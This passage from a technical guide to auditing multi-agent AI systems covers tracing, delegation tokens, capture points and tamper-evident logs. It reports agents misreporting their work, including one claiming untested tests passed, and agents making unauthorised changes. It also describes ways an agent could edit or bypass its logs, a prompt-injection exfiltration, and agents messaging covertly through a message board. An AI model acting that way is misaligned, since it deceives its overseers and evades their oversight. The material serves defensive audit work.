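Each machine times its spans by its own clock. If C's clock were 30 seconds behind B's, span 07 would appear to start at 14:03:41, before B had asked for anything. Sigelman and colleagues correct for this using the fact that a server cannot receive a request before the client sends it, or reply after the client has the answer. B waited from 14:04:10 to 14:05:40 by its own clock, so C's run must fit within that time. C's records would put the run between 14:03:41 and 14:05:09, so C's clock would have to be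 between 29 and 31 seconds behind. The estimate is this precise only because C worked for almost the whole time that B waited.

The method needs a request and a reply, so it does not work for A's list in the shared folder. Leslie Lamport described a more general solution in 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Each machine keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and adds one for every event. It sends the counter's value with every message, and the receiver sets its own counter to one more than the larger of its current value and the value it received.

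If A's counter is at 40 when it saves the list and B's is at 12 when it reads the list, B's counter jumps to 41. The record therefore places the read after the save, whatever the two machines' ordinary clocks show. The rule guarantees that every event has a higher number than any event that could have influenced it.

A higher number in a Lamport clock doesn't prove influence, because an event numbered 41 may have nothing to do with one numbered 40. Vector clocks, a later extension, keep a separate count for every machine and can show when two events could not have influenced each other. They grow with the number of agents, which becomes awkward if an orchestrator creates hundreds. Both kinds of clock show only that one event could have influenced another, not that it did. They also miss any message that travels without a counter, such as a note that an employee copies from one agent to another.

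#### Sampling

Tracing everything can add a lot of overhead, so many systems keep only a sample. In a Google test on web search, tracing every request made the average response take about 16% longer. Dapper's first production version therefore recorded about one trace in 1,024. That was enough for busy services, where a problem that appears once will appear thousands of times. The storage job ran only once, so at the same rate its trace would have had about a 0.1% chance of being recorded.

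The extra delay matters less for agents, which often wait seconds for a model to respond, but storage can still be costly. Snowflake, which sells storage and analysis for this kind of data, says that agent traces run longer than ordinary ones and contain more and larger spans. It reports that teams often sample or drop data to save money, then find gaps during an investigation.

If each component decides separately what to keep, almost every trace will be incomplete. Dapper avoids this in its central collection by computing a number between 0 and 1 from the trace identifier and keeping the trace if the number is below a set limit. Every span in a trace gives the same number, so the system keeps all of them or none. A company running agents could add a rule to keep any trace that contains a deletion, a payment or another action that is hard to undo. It would have to hold each trace until the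 job ended, since nobody knows at the start whether an agent will take such an action.

The company can't impose this rule on the storage firm. B's software can use the flag in the `traceparent` header to indicate that it is recording, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation. The firm may ignore it because of heavy load or because it doesn't trust the sender.

#### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph is better for showing where information came from. PROV, a W3C standard from 2013, has three kinds of element, connected by standard relations. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a list. An activity is something that happens, such as a search. An agent, in PROV's sense, is any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility.

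In the storage job, A's search generated the list, B's run used it, and B acted on behalf of the orchestrator. An activity can use any number of entities, so one run can use the results of two parallel searches. An investigator can start from the list and find every agent that used it, including one that read it hours later in another job.

Souza, Gueroudj and colleagues adapted this standard to AI agents in *PROV-AGENT* (2025). Their model records prompts, responses, tool runs and calls to models in the same graph as the ordinary steps of a scientific workflow. They tested it on a workflow that ran across small local devices, cloud servers and supercomputers. Users can trace the graph back from an agent's decision to the data that led to it, or forward to the later results that depended on it.

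The storage company needed to ask the second question before deleting anything. It could have answered it from a graph only if the other department's report had recorded which files it used. Provenance systems therefore need wide adoption inside a company before they are much help, and each program must do more than pass on a header. In PROV, "used" covers any reading of an entity, so the graph does not prove that the list influenced B.

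### Recording who authorised whom

The parent link in a trace shows which component called another, but not whether the caller was authorized to make the call. Trace identifiers are also weak evidence of identity. Anyone who sends a request can copy one or make one up, and W3C warns that attackers could forge matching identifiers to make monitoring data useless. The agent identifier in an OpenTelemetry span is equally weak evidence, because it is whatever value the harness wrote there.

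B deleted the files through a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. If A, B and a nightly backup script all use that account, the storage service's log shows the same name for all three, so it doesn't identify B. If B used the employee's own login instead, the log would show that the employee had deleted thousands of files, with no mention of B.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a better arrangement. Many web services use OAuth to let one program act with someone else's permission. An authorisation server gives the program an access token, which the service accepts in place of a password. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which B's token makes B look like the employee, from delegation, in which the token names both B and the employee.

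Suppose for now that all the agents use the same authorisation server. The employee signs in and approves the job, and the server gives the orchestrator a token with the employee as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. When the orchestrator hands work to B, B presents that token to the server along with proof of its own identity. The server issues a new token that names B as the actor and keeps the orchestrator as an earlier one. The same exchange for C could produce a token with these contents:

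```json
{
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "aud": "storage-firm",
  "scope": "files:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "subagent-B",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field at the top identifies the employee, `aud` gives the service that should accept the token, and `scope` gives the permission. The outer `act` field names C, which is using the token now, and the inner ones name B and the orchestrator. Read from the inside out, the `act` fields show the order in which the job passed between agents.

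To preserve the whole chain, the company should log each token's identifier and contents at each exchange. The final token shows only C's permission, and an investigator may also need to know that the orchestrator could manage the archive while B could only delete from it. The log should not contain a working copy of any token, because anyone who found one before it expired might be able to use it.

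This is much stronger evidence than a name in a log, but the standard allows servers to nest earlier actors without requiring it. It also treats earlier actors as information only, so a service must not use them to decide access. If the orchestrator gives B its own token, without an exchange, the service's log will name the orchestrator for everything B does. Even a perfect chain shows only that the server's rules permitted B to involve C. An investigator has to check the transcript to see whether the orchestrator's instructions called for it. The scope in the example is also broad enough to cover deleting any file at the storage firm, including files that were not on A's list.

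#### Proposals for agents

Several proposals adapt these ideas to AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., January 2025) proposes a separate delegation token that links the user's identity token to the agent's and states what the agent may do. A service could then check that B was acting for a real person without treating B as that person.

A 2025 internet draft on AI agents that act on behalf of users proposes naming the agent in the request for permission, so that the employee approves the orchestrator itself and not just the application it runs in. The token then records both the employee and the agent. This would make the first link in the chain more reliable, although an employee may still approve a request without reading it.

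Drafts on transaction tokens describe a short-lived, signed token that carries the user's identity and a transaction identifier between services inside a company after a request arrives. A 2025 proposal for agents adds fields for the agent and for the person or system it works for. Such a token is the closest equivalent to a `traceparent` header for authority, and logging the trace identifier next to the transaction identifier would connect the two records.

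Baggage, another W3C format, lets an application send properties of its choice along with a request. Putting the employee's identity there would be simpler, but Baggage has no signature, and any component that handles the request can change it. It is better suited to a project number or a cost code than to evidence of permission.

Some companies may prefer to send all tool calls through one gateway. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that records the identity behind each tool call and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy. Records of refused calls show what an agent tried to do beyond its permissions. If every agent uses the same account, though, the gateway's records may not show which agent made a call.

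There is no agreed system yet for linking the records of many agents. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper found that existing standards work well enough for simple agents inside one company, but that long chains of delegation and work across several companies were still unsolved problems.

### What happens between companies

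The storage firm has good reason not to continue a trace that begins elsewhere, because a customer could run up the firm's bill by marking every request for recording, or make its traces unreadable by reusing one identifier. The company sending the requests also has reason for caution, because a shared trace identifier lets the firm see which requests belong to the same job. W3C allows either side to restart the trace but advises against doing so too often. It also forbids personal information in the trace headers.

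Firms may accept outside headers only by arrangement. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds for other companies, connects the traces of builds that trigger each other. It accepts `traceparent` headers from outside only on request, according to its *Trace propagation across triggered builds*.

The two companies' records can still be linked if the storage firm restarts the trace. The firm can create its own trace for C and save the company's identifiers as a span link. It can then return its request number, which B's harness saves in span 06. Each company then has a reference to the other's records without seeing their contents. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) describes a planned update that would standardize how to send trace context back with a response, but in August 2025 that update was still a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of drafting.

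Authority has to be handed over in a similar way, because the storage firm has no reason to trust a token just because the company's server issued it. Under a draft from the OAuth working group on chaining identity across domains, the company's server gives B a signed statement meant for the storage firm's server, which checks it and issues its own token. The two firms must already have agreed to trust each other. They also have to decide how much of the chain to copy, since the company may not want to reveal the employee's name or how it organises its agents. A code that only the company can match to a person would usually be enough.

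With both arrangements in place, the evidence would be divided like this:

| | Storage company's records | Outside firm's records |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Spans 01 to 06 | Spans 07 and 08 |
| Reference to the other side | The firm's request number | The company's trace and span identifiers |
| Authority | The employee's name and the tokens for the orchestrator and B | The company's name, a code for the employee, and C's token |
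| Missing without the other side | Which files C deleted | Who in the company asked for the deletion, and why |

B's request may have listed the files for C, so the company would know what it had asked for, but only the firm's records can show which files C deleted. If neither side saved the other's identifiers, the two companies would have to match their records afterwards, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the July 2026 break-in.

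## Choosing where to record, and finding what the log misses

A trace can link only the events that software recorded. B's deletion of the sales file could leave a record in five places. B could note it, the harness could log the tool call, and a network gateway could log the request as it left the company. The operating system on B's machine could log the connection, and the storage service could log the deletion. Engineers have to choose among these capture points because each one misses something that another would record.

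| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Cost | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own notes | The plan, the stated reason and what the agent reports doing | Most individual actions | Almost nothing | Yes, the agent writes them |
| Harness | Each tool call, with the agent's inputs and the result | What a script does once the harness has started it | Milliseconds per call, plus storage | Yes, if its tools can write to the log file |
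| Network gateway | Requests that pass through it | Work on the local machine and traffic on other routes | An extra stop for every request | It may be able to go around the gateway |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The reason, and anything on another company's machines | Runs took 0.2% to 4.9% longer in two tests | Not easily without administrator rights, though some operations escape the recorder |
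| Receiving service | Requests that arrived and what the service did | The reason, and everything that happened elsewhere | Little for the customer, but the service must cooperate | Only through its requests, unless its account can change the service's logging |

### The agent's notes and the harness

An agent's own notes are the easiest record to collect but the least complete. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the harness logs of 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action, such as reading or writing a file.

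Much of this gap is unavoidable, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. A more worrying finding is that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to describe the plan instead of what they had done. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had never run them. The study gives no reliable rate for such false claims, because the judging model's verdicts matched a human reader's on only 56% of a sample. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a separate study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes (not of the sessions). B's notes are therefore an unreliable way to count deletions.

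The harness is usually the best place to start recording, because it already handles every tool call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking each action and writing a protected record before the action runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Agent B may still be able to damage the harness's log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. If B can run shell commands under the same user account as the harness, it can probably edit the file too. The company can prevent this by running the harness under a separate account, or by sending each record straight to a machine that B can't reach.

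The harness also can't track what a script does. If B wrote one to delete everything on A's list, the log would have a single line for the whole run, and "OK" would mean only that the script had finished. The script might have skipped some files or deleted others that were never on the list.

### Recording below and beyond the harness

A network gateway is a server through which a company routes its agents' requests. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* classes it as a form of boundary interception, which needs no changes inside the agent. That makes it attractive to a company with agents from several vendors. But the gateway has to be able to read the requests, so either the agents address them to the gateway or it decrypts the traffic. It also doesn't record actions that stay on B's machine. If the archive were a local drive, B could empty it without sending a request through the gateway.

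A gateway's records are complete only if the company blocks every other route out. Otherwise B's script could connect directly to the storage service. The company must also decide whether to stop all its agents when the gateway breaks down or let them carry on unrecorded. The gateway doesn't solve the problem of trust between companies either. Figuera argues in *Notarized Agents* (2026) that a record signed at a gateway still comes from the party that runs the agents.

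#### AgentSight

Recording in the operating system is harder to avoid, because every program on a machine depends on it to open files and use the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records at this level. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each of these programs for safety before running it. The agent and its harness need no changes.

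AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It copies the text that passes between the agent and its model, at the point where software on the machine encrypts or decrypts it.
2. It records the programs that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. It does the same for any program that those programs start.
3. It links these events to the model's responses. It uses the chain of programs, the time between response and event (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and any file name, command or address that appears in both.
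4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

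The average is 2.9%, which most companies could accept. But these figures are rough, because they come from only three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without, and an agent's speed varies from run to run.

In a staged attack, hidden instructions in a web page caused a coding agent to send an outside server a system file listing user accounts. The transfer was disguised as a step in building the software. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 linked ones, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. A harness might have logged the attack as one successful command. This is a good demonstration, but one attack isn't enough to estimate how often AgentSight would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

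#### Following information through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use eBPF more narrowly, to trace which files and programs an agent's work reaches. Their system marks the agent's programs, any file a marked program writes to, and any program that reads a marked file. In their test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. Agent-Warden linked that program to the agent in all 30 runs of each configuration, while an ordinary application trace of the same work ended at the agent. Runs took 0.2% to 3.5% longer with Agent-Warden.

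This would help if A left its list in a folder for B to read hours later. It would help less with the deletions, because Agent-Warden tracks reading, writing and renaming but has no rule for deletion. It also misses some faster methods of file access, and it can lose its marks when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. Like a link in a provenance graph, a mark doesn't prove influence.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 tools for recording operating-system events and found that most could not guarantee that the events they captured were complete and unaltered. With some recording methods, a hostile program can change a file name after the recorder reads it but before the kernel uses it, so the log names a harmless file. Recording after the kernel has made its own copy of the name largely avoids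 this.

The overhead of recording also depends on the work being recorded. Houssel and colleagues found that using eBPF to record file creation added 7% to 9% to processor time in a workload that wrote 50,000 files. Recording new connections or new programs added less than 2%. The overhead will be much smaller for an agent that spends its time waiting for a model than for one that sorts through an archive.

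In the storage job, the deleted files were on another machine. B's operating system could record B's connection to the storage service, but only the service could record the deletions. The service's record is the hardest for B to alter, as long as the service account can't switch off or erase the service's logs. But that record doesn't include B's reason for deleting the files.

The storage company should probably combine the harness's records with the service's, matching them by request number. Operating-system recording is worth adding on any machine where agents can run shell commands, because the harness's log is least complete there.

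### What a log can miss

The log correctly shows that the storage job's deletion succeeded. The harm came two days later in another department, so no choice of capture points could have revealed it at the time of the deletion.

A reader could have predicted the failure only by knowing what else depended on the file. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests cases like this, where the final action looks harmless alone and proves risky only when a reader reconstructs the state of the system. The benchmark can't show how common such cases are, because its cases were written to have that property, but it suggests that anyone who reviews B's log should also have a list of the scheduled reports.

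Some actions never pass a capture point, such as B's script and C's work at the outside firm. An agent may also have a second way to do the same thing, such as using a website in a browser instead of a dedicated interface. A company can find such routes by listing everything B's account and machine can reach, then working out what record each route would leave.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody meant for messages, as OpenAI's agents did with a message board in the July 2026 break-in. A shared file, a ticket comment or a file name can carry an instruction. If A renamed a folder "safe to delete" and B read the name while listing the archive, the harness would log both tool calls, but a search for messages between A and B would find none.

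Omissions are even harder to detect. B never checked whether anybody was using the files, and an ordinary log has no entry for a check that didn't happen. A reader can notice the omission only if a rule required the check. Even then, a missing entry could mean that B skipped the check or that the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For instance, the harness could write "usage check: done" or "usage check: skipped" before every deletion. If neither entry appeared, the company would know that the logging had failed.

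#### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Logging can also fail without anyone attacking it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's documents, and its audit log is supposed to show which files it opened and for whom. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, users could cause this by how they phrased a request, and it could also happen by accident.

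The gap depended on how Copilot presented its answer, which suggests that the service logged the files Copilot cited rather than the files it opened. If so, Microsoft had chosen the wrong event to record. The log was in Microsoft's own service, where neither the user nor Copilot could edit it, but this did not prevent missing entries.

Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and told the researcher that a full fix would arrive on August 17. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, saying first that customers didn't need to take any action and later that the rating was too low for one. It also said it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, almost a year earlier.

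Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a single test after the fix. It used the kind of request that had caused the gap, and the log listed the files again. The fix did not restore records of accesses that the log had already missed. A customer who never heard about the fault could search the old log, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to read a file. Microsoft should have told its customers, because only they could reconsider conclusions they had drawn from those logs.

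### Checking the log against other evidence

A company can't find these gaps by reading the same log more carefully. It needs evidence that reached it some other way.

#### Comparing the state before and after

The most direct check is to save a description of the system before the agents start and another when they finish, then list every difference. For the storage job, the description could be a list of all files with their sizes and hashes. The comparison would reveal deletions by B's script that the harness had missed, and also C's deletions if the outside firm let the company list its files there.

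*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method to test agents on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It saves the service's database before and after each task and finds every entry the agent added, removed or changed. Each change must match one the task called for, apart from details such as automatic timestamps. An agent that makes any other change fails the task, even if it did everything else correctly.

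The nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks when they had no documentation for the services. These scores don't measure how common side effects were, because an agent that changed too much and one that never finished both count as failures. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) combines before-and-after copies with logs of tool calls, resource access and messages between components. It also hides the scoring rules from the agents while they work, so they can't adapt to the rules.

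*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects separately from task success. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and defined in advance which changes the user had authorised. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate varied from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks.

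Among runs that achieved their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. On those tasks, any change counted as unauthorised, and the goal counted as achieved whatever the agent did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This is probably the better estimate for clear requests, although the tasks contained deliberate traps and newer models may behave differently.

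The experiment also relied on the log that a state comparison is meant to check, because its software replayed the successful changes from each agent's trace on a copy of the starting state. That works in a closed test where every change goes through a recorded tool, but it would miss a change made by an unrecorded script. Agent-Diff avoids this weakness by comparing the databases themselves.

Neither method would have flagged the sales file, because its deletion was an expected change. State comparison finds changes that nobody asked for, so it can't detect when the request itself was a mistake.

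The comparison is also harder to use outside a test. Hundreds of employees may change files while B is working, and the comparison doesn't show who made which change. It also misses any change made and undone between the two copies, a weakness that Houssel and colleagues point out in tools that take periodic copies of a file system. More frequent copies miss fewer of these changes but use more computing resources.

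#### Receipts from the receiving service

A receipt is a service's signed statement about a request it handled. In Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol, the storage service would carry out B's request and then write a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. The service would encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner, sign it and publish it in a public log. B and its harness couldn't forge a receipt, because they wouldn't have the service's key.

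Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. That excludes sending it to a public log, which the service can do after answering the agent. Each receipt is 467 bytes. As with records in Sharif's format, the company would need B's saved arguments to learn which file a receipt was about.

The main obstacle is adoption, because services have little reason to issue receipts for someone else's benefit. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026. Each receipt can prove that an action took place, but the owner can't be sure of having all of them, because the public log might return ten when there are twenty. If the owner finds none, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue receipts. Until services adopt them, an ordinary confirmation with a request number provides much of the practical benefit, though it is weaker evidence in a dispute.

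#### Matching the log with outside records

Many services already keep records that a company can compare with its own log. The storage service has a list of deletions, the model provider has a bill for each call, and the company's firewall has a list of connections. The comparison should run in both directions:

| | The service has a record | The service has no record |
|---|---|---|
| B's log has an entry | The two agree that the deletion happened | The request failed or never arrived, or the service's record is incomplete |
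| B's log has no entry | The log missed a deletion | Neither record can reveal the deletion, if there was one |

Request numbers make the entries easy to match. Without them, someone has to match entries by file path and approximate time, which may pair the wrong records if B tried to delete the same file twice. The company should also check that the two records are independent, because they will always agree if the storage service's list is a copy of what B's harness reported to it.

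#### Following up later

Unless it had asked the department beforehand, the company could have caught the harm to the sales report only with a later check. It could have compared every "file not found" error in the following weeks with its list of deleted files. The sales report would have produced a match on its first run, and the department could have learned within minutes which job had removed its data.

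The right delay depends on how often people use the files. Two days was enough here, but a quarterly report might not fail for three months, and an annual one for a year. Follow-up is most useful if the company can still undo the damage, so B should have moved the files to a recoverable area instead of deleting them permanently. That would have postponed some of the saving, but a few extra months of storage usually costs less than losing data. The check would still miss a report that skips missing files without an error and gives totals that are too low.

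### Estimating how much the log covers

A company with an outside list can estimate the share of actions that its log contains, which Nian and colleagues call the action coverage rate. Suppose the storage service lists several thousand deletions by B's account, and only B used that account during the job. An analyst picks 100 of these deletions at random and looks for each in the harness's log. If 93 have a matching entry, the estimated coverage is 93%.

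Another random sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the analyst should also report a range. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 88% to 98%, but it works poorly when the share is close to 100%. Wilson's formula is more reliable there:

```
p = 0.93 (share matched)   n = 100 (sample size)   z = 1.96 (for 95%)

centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                  = 0.914
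half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)   = 0.052
```

The interval therefore runs from about 86% to 97%. If the analyst repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true coverage. A sample of 1,000 with 930 matches would narrow the interval to between 91% and 94%. Even if all 100 records matched, the true coverage could be as low as 96%, so a job with 4,000 deletions could have up to about 150 unrecorded.

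The sample has to be random, because the first 100 deletions of the day might all come from B's ordinary tool calls, before B switched to a script. The analyst also has to draw the sample from the service's list. Checking entries from B's log against that list would test whether the entries are true, but it would not find deletions missing from the log.

The estimate applies only to actions that the outside list could contain. It doesn't cover files that B deleted on its own machine, anything C did at the other firm, or deletions that the storage service failed to record. It also doesn't apply to next month's job, because B may use different tools.

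A match also doesn't mean the log entry is useful. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage from record fidelity, the share of required details that a reader can recover from each recorded action. A log could include every deletion and still omit the file paths. The sales file's deletion was in B's log from the start, so even 100% coverage would not have revealed that anyone still needed the file.

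The percentage also doesn't show whether the missing entries matter. An agent or employee could hide one deletion in a log with 99.9% coverage, so the analyst should investigate each of the seven unmatched records. If all seven came from the same script, the company has one route to fix and can search the service's list for everything else the script deleted. If they are scattered across ordinary tool calls, the harness is probably losing records, and the company should be wary of its logs from other jobs too.

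## Making changes to the record detectable

Even a log that contains every deletion is weak evidence if someone could have edited it afterwards. After the sales report failed, the engineer who set up B might want to change one line before anyone else read it, and the company might want to do the same if a customer demanded compensation. Nobody can make a file on the company's own machines impossible to change, but cryptography can make changes detectable, as long as someone checks the file and has something to compare it with.

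The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that Sharif's Agent Audit Trail format uses to link records. Changing one character of a record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. Most of the designs below use SHA-256, whose 32-byte hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

A digital signature shows who produced a record, unlike a hash, which anyone can compute. The signer computes the signature from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the data or the signature changes, the check fails. Some agents sign their web requests this way.

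### A chain of five records

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. The table shows B's log as if B had deleted only three files itself. The hashes are invented and have four characters instead of 64.

| Record | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:40, B starts | none | `5c1e` |
| 2 | 14:02:06, B deletes `/archive/web/2023-logs.zip` | `5c1e` | `a907` |
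| 3 | 14:02:07, B deletes `/archive/sales/2024-q3.csv` | `a907` | `3fd2` |
| 4 | 14:02:08, B deletes `/archive/hr/2022-leave.csv` | `3fd2` | `e84b` |
| 5 | 14:04:10, B asks C to delete the remaining files | `e84b` | `71c6` |

The harness computes each record's hash from the event and the previous record's hash. To check the chain, an auditor's software recomputes every hash and confirms that the next record contains it.

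Suppose the engineer changes the path in record 3 to `/archive/sales/2019-q3.csv`, a file that nobody needed. The software now computes `0b95` for record 3, but the log has `3fd2`, so the check fails. If the engineer replaces `3fd2` with `0b95`, record 3 passes, but record 4 still gives `3fd2` as the previous hash. Correcting record 4 changes its hash, so record 5 no longer matches. Removing record 3 or swapping it with another record breaks the chain in the same way.

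A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the record. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in different orders, which produces different hashes, so a design has to specify the format down to the byte. The documentation for waxseal, a small open-source library for agent logs, describes a company that added fields to its hash without marking the change, which made every older record fail the check. The library therefore stores a format identifier with each record and reports records in an unknown format as unverifiable rather than tampered with.

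### What a chain can't detect

The engineer can also recompute the hashes of records 3, 4 and 5. This takes a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain that ends in `d21a` instead of `71c6`. Nobody will notice the edit unless they kept a copy of `71c6` where the engineer couldn't change it.

Removing the newest records is even easier, because the first three records still form a valid chain without records 4 and 5. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a test in which the software detected every changed field and forged signature but missed deletions from the end "because nothing records how long the chain should be".

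An event that the harness never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. If B's script deleted files and the harness didn't log the deletions, the chain still links the recorded events before and after them without a break. Numbering the records doesn't help, because only recorded events get numbers. The waxseal library reports failed writes separately from the result of the chain check, but it can't count an event that no program passed to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as something its design does not try to provide.

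#### Drafts that promise to reveal omissions

Two internet drafts from 2026 make stronger claims. *NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026) specifies a hash chain for the reasoning and actions of an agent, or "non-human entity" (NHE). According to its abstract, an independent checker can detect any omission. The checker can do so if someone removes a record from the middle of the chain and leaves the rest unchanged, but not if they recompute the chain, cut off its end or never record the event.

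Ruvalcaba concedes much of this in the draft's security section, noting that anyone able to rebuild the whole chain can produce a consistent alternative. Companies that need to rule this out must sign the chain, publish its latest hash elsewhere, or do both. Signing alone isn't enough if the company is the suspect, because it can sign the rewritten chain too. Ruvalcaba also suggests keeping a second copy of the chain locally. Comparing the two copies can reveal a record that failed to reach the main log, but not an event missing from both.

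Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, describes a single file that contains an agent session's log, a signature and a script for checking them. The draft claims to prove "completeness", meaning that nobody has inserted or deleted actions. Its problems go beyond missing records:

- The hash covers the record number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. The file path is an input, so the engineer could change it in record 3 without changing any hash.
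- The signature is optional, and the public key comes in the same file. Someone who rewrites the log can sign it with a new key.
- The checking steps in the draft never compare the signed hash with the log.

This version of AIVS would therefore be poor evidence of which files B deleted.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) requires a checker to receive the whole chain from its first record. To detect whether records are missing from the end, the checker also needs a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the chain's latest record number and hash. Without one, it must report that it could not determine whether records are missing, rather than report that none are. Toraman adds that someone who withholds both the newest records and the checkpoint leaves no sign of the omission in what they hand over.

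All three drafts are individual submissions with no official standing. The AIVS version expired in September 2026, and the other two expire in February 2027. Ruvalcaba leaves the exact encoding of records to a later version. Neither the NHE draft nor AIVS reports measured overhead.

### Keys that change with every record

One remedy protects old records even if an attacker takes over the machine that stores them. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a secret key that changes after every record. For B's log, it would work like this:

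1. Before B starts, its harness and a trusted machine agree on a secret key.
2. When the harness writes a record, it uses the current key to compute a keyed hash of the chain so far, and stores the result with the record.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, then permanently erases the old key.
4. Later, the trusted machine works through the same keys from the start and checks every keyed hash.

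Suppose B uses a shell command to take over the harness's machine just after record 5. It finds the sixth key but can't run the hash backwards to recover the third, so it can't make a changed record 3 pass the check. B can delete records, but it can't write valid replacements. A normal log ends with a closing record, so the trusted machine would detect a log that stopped early.

The method protects only what the harness wrote before the takeover. After that, B has the current key and can log anything. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker may leave the old records alone and keep writing ordinary-looking ones. The trusted machine's owner can also forge the whole log, because the original secret generates every key. If the company owns that machine, the method protects the company against B but gives the outside firm no reason to trust the log.

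Schneier and Kelsey also say that none of this is necessary if a fast, reliable connection lets the trusted machine store every record as it appears. Most companies' agents probably have such a connection, and sending records to that machine immediately is simpler. Changing keys makes more sense for an agent on a laptop or another device that is often offline. Even then, the software has to erase old keys, and the waxseal documentation warns that Python cannot reliably erase them from memory.

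### Merkle trees

To check one old record in a hash chain, an auditor needs a hash for every record that came after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduce this work with a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. For four records, the tree looks like this:

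```
                 root = hash(AB, CD)
                /                   \
        AB = hash(A, B)       CD = hash(C, D)
          /       \             /       \
         A         B           C         D
     record 1  record 2    record 3  record 4
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches a root that the auditor already has, record 3 was in the log when the company computed that root.

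Every doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof:

```
1,048,576 records = 2^20 records, so the proof needs 20 hashes
20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

Proving the same for the oldest record in a chain of that length would take more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes. In Crosby and Wallach's test with 80 million records, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The 3 kilobytes is more than the simple formula gives, partly because a proof from a log that is still growing can need up to twice as many hashes.

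A different proof shows that the company has only added records since the last check. Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. The company sends one hash that covers the four new records. The auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new root. If the company had changed any old record, the result would not match the new root. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

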